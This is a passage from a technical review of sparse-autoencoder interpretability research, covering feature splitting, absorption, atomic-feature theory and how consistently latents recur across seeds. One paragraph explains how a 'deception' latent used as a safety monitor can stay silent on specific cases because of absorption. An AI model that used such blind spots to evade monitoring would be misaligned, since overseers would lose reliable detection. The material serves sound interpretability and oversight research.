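Leask and colleagues tested both readings on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They took a latent from a larger SAE, added it to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE without harm.

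Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified latents by direction. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The other novel latents followed a similar pattern on average.

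The researchers then turned one SAE into the next in four stages, from 768 latents to 12,288, by adding the novel latents one at a time and swapping the rest in groups. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average. So a small dictionary leaves some things out, as well as describing others more coarsely.

The swapped groups did not all show simple splitting, because some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". If those two directions are perpendicular and the compound contains them in equal parts, its similarity to each is 1/√2, or about 0.71, just above the threshold. Similarities between the two smallest SAEs formed a cluster near 1 with a long tail of lower values, so the division into novel and reconstruction latents imposes a threshold on a continuous range. Leask and colleagues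 lowered this threshold to 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs.

### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain compounds, researchers should be able to break them down. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

In the best-known example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction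 became only slightly worse.

This is good evidence that many latents in a large dictionary share parts with one another, but the parts don't fully describe the latents, since the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in their directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the four wrong candidates were random latents, and it is easy to connect "scientists" and "Germany" with Einstein when the alternatives are unrelated to either.

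Breaking a unit into parts also doesn't show that the parts are more basic. The model may well represent "Einstein" in its own right, as well as representing that Einstein was a scientist. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and they advise analysts to try several sizes and keep the one that works best for the task. They also don't claim that the meta-latents are the true units.

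### Why a general latent falls silent

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for words starting with L in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l. An analyst can find both and use them together. They also found a worse kind of splitting, in which a general latent covers nearly every case but misses some that its label implies it covers.

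Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task. They gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded its activation at that word. First letters suit this test because the right answer is always clear. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the latent that best matched it.

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". It responded to most words that do, but not to "short", although the model can spell "short" and a probe for the same property classified it correctly. Latent 1085 was active on "short" instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

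Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. Removing latent 1085, the "short" latent, made the model much less likely to answer "S", but removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. The latent had therefore taken over the information that the word starts with S, which is why they call the phenomenon absorption.

#### The arithmetic of absorption

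The sparsity penalty rewards absorption, as a small example shows. Let u be the direction for "starts with L" and v the direction for "lion". Both have length 1, they are perpendicular, and the activation for the word "lion" is u + v. An SAE with two latents can represent it in either of two ways:

| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "L" latent | u | u |
| Direction of the "lion" latent | v | (u + v)/√2 |
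| Strengths on "lion" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | about 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both versions have two latents and reconstruct the word perfectly, but the merged version incurs a smaller penalty, whether the penalty is based on activation strengths or the number of active latents. It also requires the "L" latent to be inactive on that word. If that latent were also active at strength 1, the reconstruction would be 2u + v, which contains "starts with L" twice. The "L" latent still works normally on "lamp" if "lamp" has no latent of its own. An analyst would therefore see a latent that responds to L words with a few odd exceptions.

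Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They made four features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then let one feature occur only when another was present, as "lion" occurs only with "starts with L". The latent for the general feature did not activate when the specific feature was present, even though the dictionary had a latent for each. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this case.

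In real models, they counted a word as absorbed only if the probe was right, every latent for that letter was inactive, and a single other latent that pointed partly in the probe's direction was clearly the most important for the answer. This strict definition excludes cases where the general latent is merely weaker or where several latents together take its place. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some of their own for Llama and Qwen. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

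#### What silence means for a monitor

Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent as an alarm. Suppose a company monitors a latent labelled "deception" and takes it as a good sign when the latent is inactive. If fake invoices are common enough in the SAE's training data to have their own latent, that latent may absorb the general one, which will then stay inactive on fake invoices. People usually check a label by reading the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, which would not reveal the problem because those inputs don't include the ones where the latent should have been active and wasn't.

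*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also concludes that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent, because of splitting and absorption. An active latent is better evidence that the information is present, as long as someone has checked what the latent responds to. To show that a property is absent, an analyst would need to collect labelled examples of it, including examples of its specific kinds, and test whether any combination of latents detects them all.

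### The case for atomic features

The evidence so far suggests that dictionary units depend heavily on settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that this evidence is still compatible with the model having a definite list of features, and that large enough dictionaries recover more and more of that list.

They start from the linear representation hypothesis, in which the activation for an input x is a sum of feature directions:

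f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each strength z is zero or positive, and no input has more than K features present. Their starting postulate also says that the directions are distinct enough for nobody to confuse two descriptions. Formally, if A is the matrix whose columns are the directions, there is a fixed γ > 0 such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The number 2K comes from comparing two descriptions, since each uses up to K features and their difference can involve all of them. If the difference is not zero, the two activations must differ too.

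The theorem needs one more assumption, which Peng and colleagues call richness. Every combination of K features must occur, and the strengths within each combination must vary freely enough that no finite set of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. The list of features is then unique, because any other dictionary with M entries that describes every activation exactly must use more than K of them on some inputs. Such a dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K on some inputs, and one of any size must sometimes use at least K. They verified their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so any dispute is about the assumptions.

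Each coloured shape has one colour and one form, so K is 2, yet nine compound latents can describe every shape with only one latent active at a time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the example isn't rich. No shape is both red and blue, and colour and form always have the same strength. If a strongly blue object could be only faintly square, a single "blue square" latent could no longer reproduce it, and the compounds would lose their advantage.

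#### What a dictionary that is too small should find

A real dictionary has fewer entries than the model has features, so uniqueness alone predicts little about it. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. A good dictionary of size m then recovers every feature for which

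pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Growing the dictionary shrinks T(m), so it recovers further down the list and keeps what it already had. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary 100 times as large is sure to recover only about ten times as many. In simulations the share was much higher.

They explain this with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might save effort by coining one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need that word plus another for "no pavement", which is as long as using separate words and more awkward. The result requires that the number of active latents match K and that, in every pair of features, each sometimes occur without the other.

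This last condition excludes hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "lion" never occurs without a general one such as "starts with L". Hierarchies are exactly what leads to absorption, so Peng and colleagues treat them separately. For a general feature a₁ and a specific feature a₂, they use the identity

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

If both strengths are equal and λ is −1, the general latent's strength becomes zero and the specific latent's direction becomes a₂ + a₁, as in the "lion" example. But latents can't have negative strengths, so this fails if "lion" is stronger than "starts with L" on some input. Peng and colleagues assume that such inputs exist, and prove that a large enough dictionary then has one latent that is active whenever the general feature is present and another for each specific feature. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, every feature had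 strength 1, so absorption did not reduce accuracy. The two results are compatible, and which one applies to a real model depends on how freely strengths vary in it.

### Testing the theory on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that computers can find texts with similar meanings. They used Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which is based on Llama. They ran about 90 million texts through each and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 latents to 131,072. The number of active latents rose with size, from 32 to 128.

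#### Latents that survive in every larger dictionary

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. They repeated the comparison with smaller SAEs that could use 128 latents at a time, as many as the largest SAE.

| Dictionary size | Gemini | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron | Nemotron, 128 active |
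|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs survived in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing latents by when they were active, instead of by their direction, gave 60 and 66 per cent. Changing the random seed made little difference to survival, although SAEs trained from different seeds also disagree with each other. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, the survivors were mostly the common latents, as the theory predicts. A randomly chosen survivor was more common than a randomly chosen non-survivor 80 to 92 per cent of the time.

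These are the best results so far on whether a unit persists when the number of units changes, but a latent can change a good deal and still count as a match. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a merged "lion" latent that is half "starts with L" would match a pure "lion" latent. The comparison of when latents are active is less affected by this problem.

#### Latents shared across training data

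The second prediction is that SAEs trained on two different sets of texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four parts of it: texts from datasets built on Wikipedia, texts from other datasets, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents had a match in another SAE. At most 15 per cent of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, had a match, and the share was usually close to zero.

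The full collection contains all four parts, so some pairs in this comparison share training texts, and the upper end of the range probably overstates the agreement between unrelated datasets. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because when two directions have nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely within their plane. Still, the comparison shows that similar data alone doesn't guarantee similar units.

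#### General latents that disappear and return

The third and most surprising prediction is that a general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should come back once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog". If the dictionary has one latent for the family, it learns a blend that is active on every pet. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent covers both animals. With three, it can learn each feature separately, and the general latent returns. They call the blends molecules because, in their theory, the blends are made of atoms.

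They looked for this pattern in word prefixes, city locations and species classification. For each category, they picked the best single latent using half the examples, then tested it on the rest. On average, recovery was best at the two largest dictionary sizes at every level, from continents to countries and from kingdoms to genera. The table shows the loss and return for words starting with "a" in the Gemini model, measured as the share of words on which the best "a" latent was active.

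| Dictionary size | Active latents | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary with 2,048 latents represented "a" mostly through separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". Each combined the general "a" direction with a direction specific to its prefix. The dictionary with 131,072 latents also had latents for these prefixes, along with a general "a" latent that stayed active when they were active.

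However, the largest SAE in this table had 64 times as many latents as the middle one and could also use four times as many at once. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This fits with absorption, since silencing the general latent to reduce the number of active latents is unnecessary when the SAE has spare capacity. The return of the "a" latent is therefore weak evidence for an effect of size alone.

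However, allowing 128 active latents made survival across dictionary sizes worse in five of the six comparisons in the earlier table. The best number of active latents seems to grow with the dictionary, and the analyst has to find it without knowing K.

The latents' directions provide another test for absorption. If the "ab" and "ap" latents each combine equal parts of a shared "a" direction and a direction of their own, and these directions are all perpendicular, the latents' similarity is 0.5. If absorption has ended, it should be near zero. Among latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median similarity was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.01 in the largest. The largest SAE also contained 114,762 pairs in which a general latent was usually active along with a more specific one, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Searching for these pairs can't measure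 how common absorption is, because a general latent that no longer activates on the specific cases never forms such a pair.

Peng and colleagues also explained latents from small dictionaries as sums of latents from large ones, the reverse of what Leask and colleagues did. One latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They rebuilt its direction from 17 latents of the largest SAE, with a similarity of 0.975, and the main ones each had a narrower meaning. Neither kind of sum shows by itself whether the small or the large dictionary's latents are more basic. Peng and colleagues need their theorem to show that, so their conclusion depends on the theorem's assumptions.

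### Clusters shrink, but latents can overlap

Adding units has a different effect in k-means, where each activation belongs to exactly one cluster, so a new cluster has to take its members from existing ones. If "cheese" becomes a cluster, its members no longer belong to "food". A new latent doesn't have to take activations from existing latents, because "food" and "cheese" can both be active on the same text.

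Peng and colleagues compared clustering and SAEs on the same embeddings, using between 512 and 131,072 units. As the number of units grew, the clusters became steadily smaller. The larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as the smaller ones and added a growing number of narrow ones. The result was similar when every SAE had 128 active latents.

Part of this difference is built into the methods. The shares of all clusters must add up to 1, so the average cluster contains 0.2 per cent of the texts when there are 512 clusters and 0.0008 per cent when there are 131,072. The average share must also fall in an SAE with a fixed number of active latents. The broad latents could have disappeared as this average fell, but they survived in the SAEs.

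The comparison also helps explain absorption. An SAE with only one active latent per input, at a fixed strength, is k-means, so every new latent takes inputs from an old one. With more active latents, a general and a specific latent can both be active on the same input. When "short" activates a more specific latent instead of the one for words starting with S, the SAE is acting like a clustering algorithm for that word. How often this happens depends partly on how many active latents the analyst allows.

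### Do the results carry over to other activations?

Most interpretability research is about the activations inside a language model as it generates text, and Peng and colleagues leave these for future tests. These activations include the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The residual stream holds one activation per word or word fragment and has to carry whatever later layers need, including spelling, grammar and position, whereas an embedding only has to place a text near similar ones.

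The evidence from residual streams is less encouraging. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across the full range of Gemma SAEs they tested, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity was not enough to solve it. With few active latents, the first-letter latents were rarely wrong but missed many words. As the number of active latents increased, they missed fewer words but responded to more of the wrong ones. In the embedding models, by contrast, more active latents restored the general latent. On Peng and colleagues' account, the Gemma SAEs may have been too small or had the wrong number of active latents. Settling this would require repeating the first-letter test on residual streams while increasing the dictionary size and the number of active latents together.

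#### Continuous features and the postulate

Curves raise a more basic problem, because some of them break the postulate outright. Suppose a model's activations form a circle centred on zero, and x and x′ are inputs at opposite points. Then f(x) + f(x′) = 0, and therefore

A(z(x) + z(x′)) = 0

The list z(x) + z(x′) has no negative entries, isn't all zeros and has at most 2K nonzero entries. Under the postulate, A can't map such a list to zero, so no list of atomic features can describe this circle.

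A circle inside a language model usually comes with other features, such as one for "this is a weekday", which lift it away from zero. Opposite points then no longer cancel, and the postulate can hold. For example, three latents at the corners of a triangle drawn around the lifted circle reconstruct every point on it exactly, but so do the corners of any other triangle around it. Uniqueness fails because the circle ties the three strengths together, so they don't occur in every combination and the example doesn't meet the richness condition. The theorem therefore doesn't determine a single set of units, whether the curve breaks the postulate or only the richness condition.

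Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce curves. They measured how strongly twelve month-related latents activated on 366 dates, ignoring the latents' directions. When they plotted the main variation in these strengths, the days of the year again formed a curve. They got the same result for colours with eight colour latents. This shows that overlapping latents preserve the order, but latents that tile a curve would do so too, since neighbouring tiles are active together near their shared border. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents by inspection. The experiment therefore fits their theory but doesn't favour it over tiling.

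Peng and colleagues matched latents between SAEs trained on different data, using a similarity threshold of 0.7. Tiles can easily pass this threshold, because when five evenly spaced latents cover a circle, every direction on it has a similarity of at least 0.81 to one of them. Peng and colleagues therefore also used a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if neither latent has another possible partner above 0.7. A circle covered by eight or more evenly spaced latents would always fail this rule, since every direction has at least two possible partners. Under the stricter rule, the share of latents that matched fell only slightly, from 26–59 to 25–57 per cent. Finely spaced tiles on circles therefore can't make up much of what these SAEs have in common, although they may well be among the latents that didn't match.

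In Llama's residual stream, however, the SAEs in which Bhalla and colleagues found dilution mostly had about as many active latents as the larger embedding SAEs, or more. In their artificial data, too many active latents made dilution worse. An analyst who raises the number to bring back general latents may therefore make curves harder to recognise. If a model contains both separate features and curves, there may be no number of active latents that suits both.

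### Splits with an arbitrary boundary

Some splits follow a distinction that people recognise, such as the one between capital and small letters, but others don't. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported that SAEs could divide a simple yes-or-no feature into many latents with no clear interpretation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incoherent splitting" for cases where two latents divide one concept without a meaningful boundary.

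They built a tool for finding such pairs and gave it to three interpretability researchers, along with an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that had 16,384 latents. In one pair, a latent responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and its partner responded only to "state". A language model had described each latent accurately. A researcher found the fault only by comparing the two and noticing that the first seemed to respond to every "sta" word except "state".

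This looks like absorption. If so, the sparsity penalty explains the boundary, because "state" is a common word and giving it its own latent lets the SAE use one fewer active latent when the word appears. The boundary is still arbitrary as a description of what "sta" words have in common. An analyst who sees only the first latent's description would wrongly expect it to respond to "state".

The three researchers found 57, 18 and 42 latents with incoherent splits, at most about 0.35 per cent of the dictionary. These counts are probably too low, because each researcher labelled only a small sample and a classifier extended the labels to the rest. Each researcher's session recovered only 23 to 44 per cent of the incoherent splits identified in a more careful set of labels by one of the authors and a language model.

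By default, the tool also compared only latents whose directions had a similarity above 0.4, but absorption doesn't require directions that similar. The latent that took over "short" had a similarity of 0.12 to the probe for words starting with S, because most of its direction represented the word itself. A search for similar latents could easily miss such a pair, and so would anyone reading the two descriptions separately.

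## Dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds

An SAE with a different dictionary size has a different training problem, so we should expect somewhat different latents, but a new random seed changes only where training starts. If the latents are units of the model itself, two SAEs trained with the same settings on the same data should learn the same latents.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that standard SAEs for GPT-2 small, which used ReLU and a penalty on the latents' strengths, learned similar latents from different seeds. Researchers later found much less similarity when they tested the newer TopK design and larger models.

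### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 latents and processed the same eight billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order. The order of latents within an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one need not correspond to latent 12 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

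Each latent has two directions that could be used to match it with a latent in the other dictionary. Its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction, and its encoder direction (a row of W_enc) determines which activations it responds to. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The similarities formed a high group and a low group, which gives some support for using a cutoff between them.

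By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and found that about 35 per cent of latents had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added SAE, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

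Agreement also depended on the settings. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, as did TopK SAEs with more active latents. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with a penalty on activation strength agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity, which helps explain the earlier optimism.

Unmatched latents can be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unmatched ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A latent can therefore have a high-scoring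 description and still be missing from another run, and a single run misses interpretable latents that other runs find.

### How often a latent comes back

With only two SAEs, a latent is either shared or not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 so that they could estimate how likely each latent is to reappear. All were TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. The researchers chose one SAE as a reference and searched the other 95 for a match to each of its latents. If eᵢ is a latent's decoder direction in the reference and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ are the directions in run k, its estimated reappearance probability is

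p̂ᵢ = (1/95) · (number of runs k with maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7)

A latent with a match in 57 of the 95 runs gets a score of 0.6. Unlike the Hungarian algorithm, this rule can match two latents to the same partner, but the two methods produced nearly all the same matches.

The average probability of reappearing was about 0.75, but this average mixes two rather different groups, and few latents were near it. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. Another 10 per cent, the unstable latents, reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the runs.

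The size of each group depends on the kind of SAE. The table shows some of the designs tested on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

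The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Allowing more active latents in the TopK SAEs improved reconstruction but made the dictionaries less stable. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since JumpReLU explained almost as much variance as TopK with 64 active latents and had a third as many unstable latents.

#### What the unstable latents contribute

To find out how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some latents by setting their strengths to zero. They measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when they put the damaged reconstruction back into it. Stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, so removing equal numbers would have made the stable latents look more important. To offset this, they removed four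 unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did little harm, much less than removing the stable ones.

Because this is an average over ordinary text, a latent that matters only in a rare situation would hardly affect it. The test therefore can't show that unstable latents are safe to ignore when searching for rare but dangerous behaviour.

The two groups also differ in content. Descriptions of unstable latents tended to concern spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while stable latents more often responded to phrases such as "no longer" or to broader topics. "Substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. Given 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone 88 per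 cent of the time.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

A latent that never reappears might be noise. It might also be one part of a description that another run replaced with an equally good one. Suppose that part of a model's activity spreads over a plane in every direction, and an SAE covers the plane with three latents that point to the corners of a triangle:

a₁ = (1, 0),  a₂ = (−½, √3/2),  a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

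From another seed, the SAE might learn the opposite triangle:

b₁ = (−1, 0),  b₂ = (½, −√3/2),  b₃ = (½, √3/2)

The cosine similarities between the two sets are as follows.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

No pair reaches 0.7, so all six latents count as unmatched. But either set reconstructs every point of the plane exactly, with at most two latents active. Any two latents from the same triangle form a basis for the plane, so both sets span the same subspace. Each latent in one set is also the sum of two in the other; for example, b₃ = a₁ + a₂. As with the rotations of the circle, nothing in the data favors one set over the other.

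Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2. They estimated that the unstable latents effectively used 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80 to 81 per cent for the stable ones. They also found that the main directions of the unstable latents in one run accounted for nearly as much of the unstable latents in a second run as the second run's own main directions did.

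Overlap alone would prove little, because the subspace has more than 450 effective dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 per cent of any direction's squared length on average. Directions taken from another run did almost as well as a run's own, which is better evidence. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run also worked about equally well on another run, which would not happen if unstable latents pointed in random directions.

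Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that a shared subspace is enough to produce the two groups. They built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time, but latents for the twenty reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

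### What counts as the same latent

All these figures rest on comparing directions, which is only one way to decide whether two latents are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set out two others. One compares when the latents are active. If hⱼ and hₖ are the strengths of two latents and E is the average over inputs, their activation similarity is

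ρ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²])

The other comparison is causal. It removes each latent's contribution from the activation in turn and compares the resulting changes in the model's output.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction similarity and activation similarity can differ completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents with the same direction have a direction similarity of 1, but their activation similarity is 0 if, for example, one is active only on capital letters and the other only on small letters. Two latents at right angles have a direction similarity of 0, but their activation similarity is 1 if they are active on exactly the same inputs in the same proportions.

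Whether a split latent counts as a match depends on both the similarity measure and the threshold. Suppose one SAE has a broad latent and another replaces it with n narrower latents that keep its direction and divide its activity equally. Each narrow latent then has a direction similarity of 1 to the broad one but an activation similarity of only 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. With a threshold of 0.7 on activation similarity, a two-way split would count as a match but a three-way split would not.

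Causal similarity depends on the later layers too. If these act on the activation like a fixed matrix J, it equals

ρ · cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

where dⱼ and dₖ are the decoder directions. Latents that are active on different inputs therefore have different effects, however similar their directions are. But latents at right angles can have the same effect if J turns their directions into one. A seed experiment that compares only directions could miss both cases.

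#### Checking matches by activity

Latents that matched by direction usually responded to the same tokens in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds. With 64 active latents, 64 per cent of latents had a match by direction in both other runs. On new text, the activation strengths of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the next most similar direction in the other run had a correlation of at most 0.03.

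Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a match is any nearby direction in a shared subspace. The finding doesn't contradict the GPT-2 results, because those concern latents that fail to match. A dictionary can contain both latents that reliably recur across runs and a subspace that every run divides differently.

#### Scores and partial matches

A single score for the whole dictionary can hide such a mixture. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs and that pessimism about SAEs is overdone. They use the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents and report the average similarity, which reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. That average is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, since it would result if 42 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the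 rest 0.68, just below the threshold.

The measure also ignores the sign of each similarity. For the two triangles, it would pair a₁ with b₁ and indicate perfect agreement, although these latents are active on opposite sides of the plane.

Suvorikova and colleagues propose matching latents by degree. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared strength, then distribute the weights of one dictionary over the latents of the other in a way that keeps the total penalty low. The penalty is larger for moving weight between less similar latents. In a small model trained on children's stories, 98.75 per cent of the weight of one latent, which responded to "mom", "dad" and "my", went to a latent with the same top words. But this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight, so the match was nearly complete in one direction and only about half complete in the other.

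The method also shows that dictionaries disagree disproportionately on their weakest latents. Across three models and two dictionary sizes, these latents together had 10 per cent of the total weight but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement. This fits the finding that unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction.

### Agreement keeps growing after the error is low

The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's rule and also reported how often matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave a latent the same partner, regardless of how similar the two latents were. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the number of active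 latents per batch instead of per input.

| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million activations and very close at 25 million. Someone who stopped training once the error levelled off would therefore have a dictionary that reconstructs well but whose latents would still change with more training. Many of the benchmark scores researchers use to compare SAEs also did not improve steadily with more data, so they would not have revealed this.

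If both pairings match a latent to the same partner, that is weak evidence that the two latents have the same meaning. One latent in the SAE trained on 5 million activations responded to the word "average" in statistical text, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical formatting. Both pairings matched these two latents, but their similarity was below 0.2.

Both latents in that pair have the number 2782 in their respective dictionaries, and in another of the three published examples both have the number 1507. These matches would be extremely unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random directions. If they did, the table measures the effect of data from a fixed starting point, and SAEs from different seeds would probably agree less.

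Longer training also makes latents more stable across seeds. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could clearly label as stable or unstable, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion. But in the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share levelled off at around 8 per cent, even with ten billion tokens of training.

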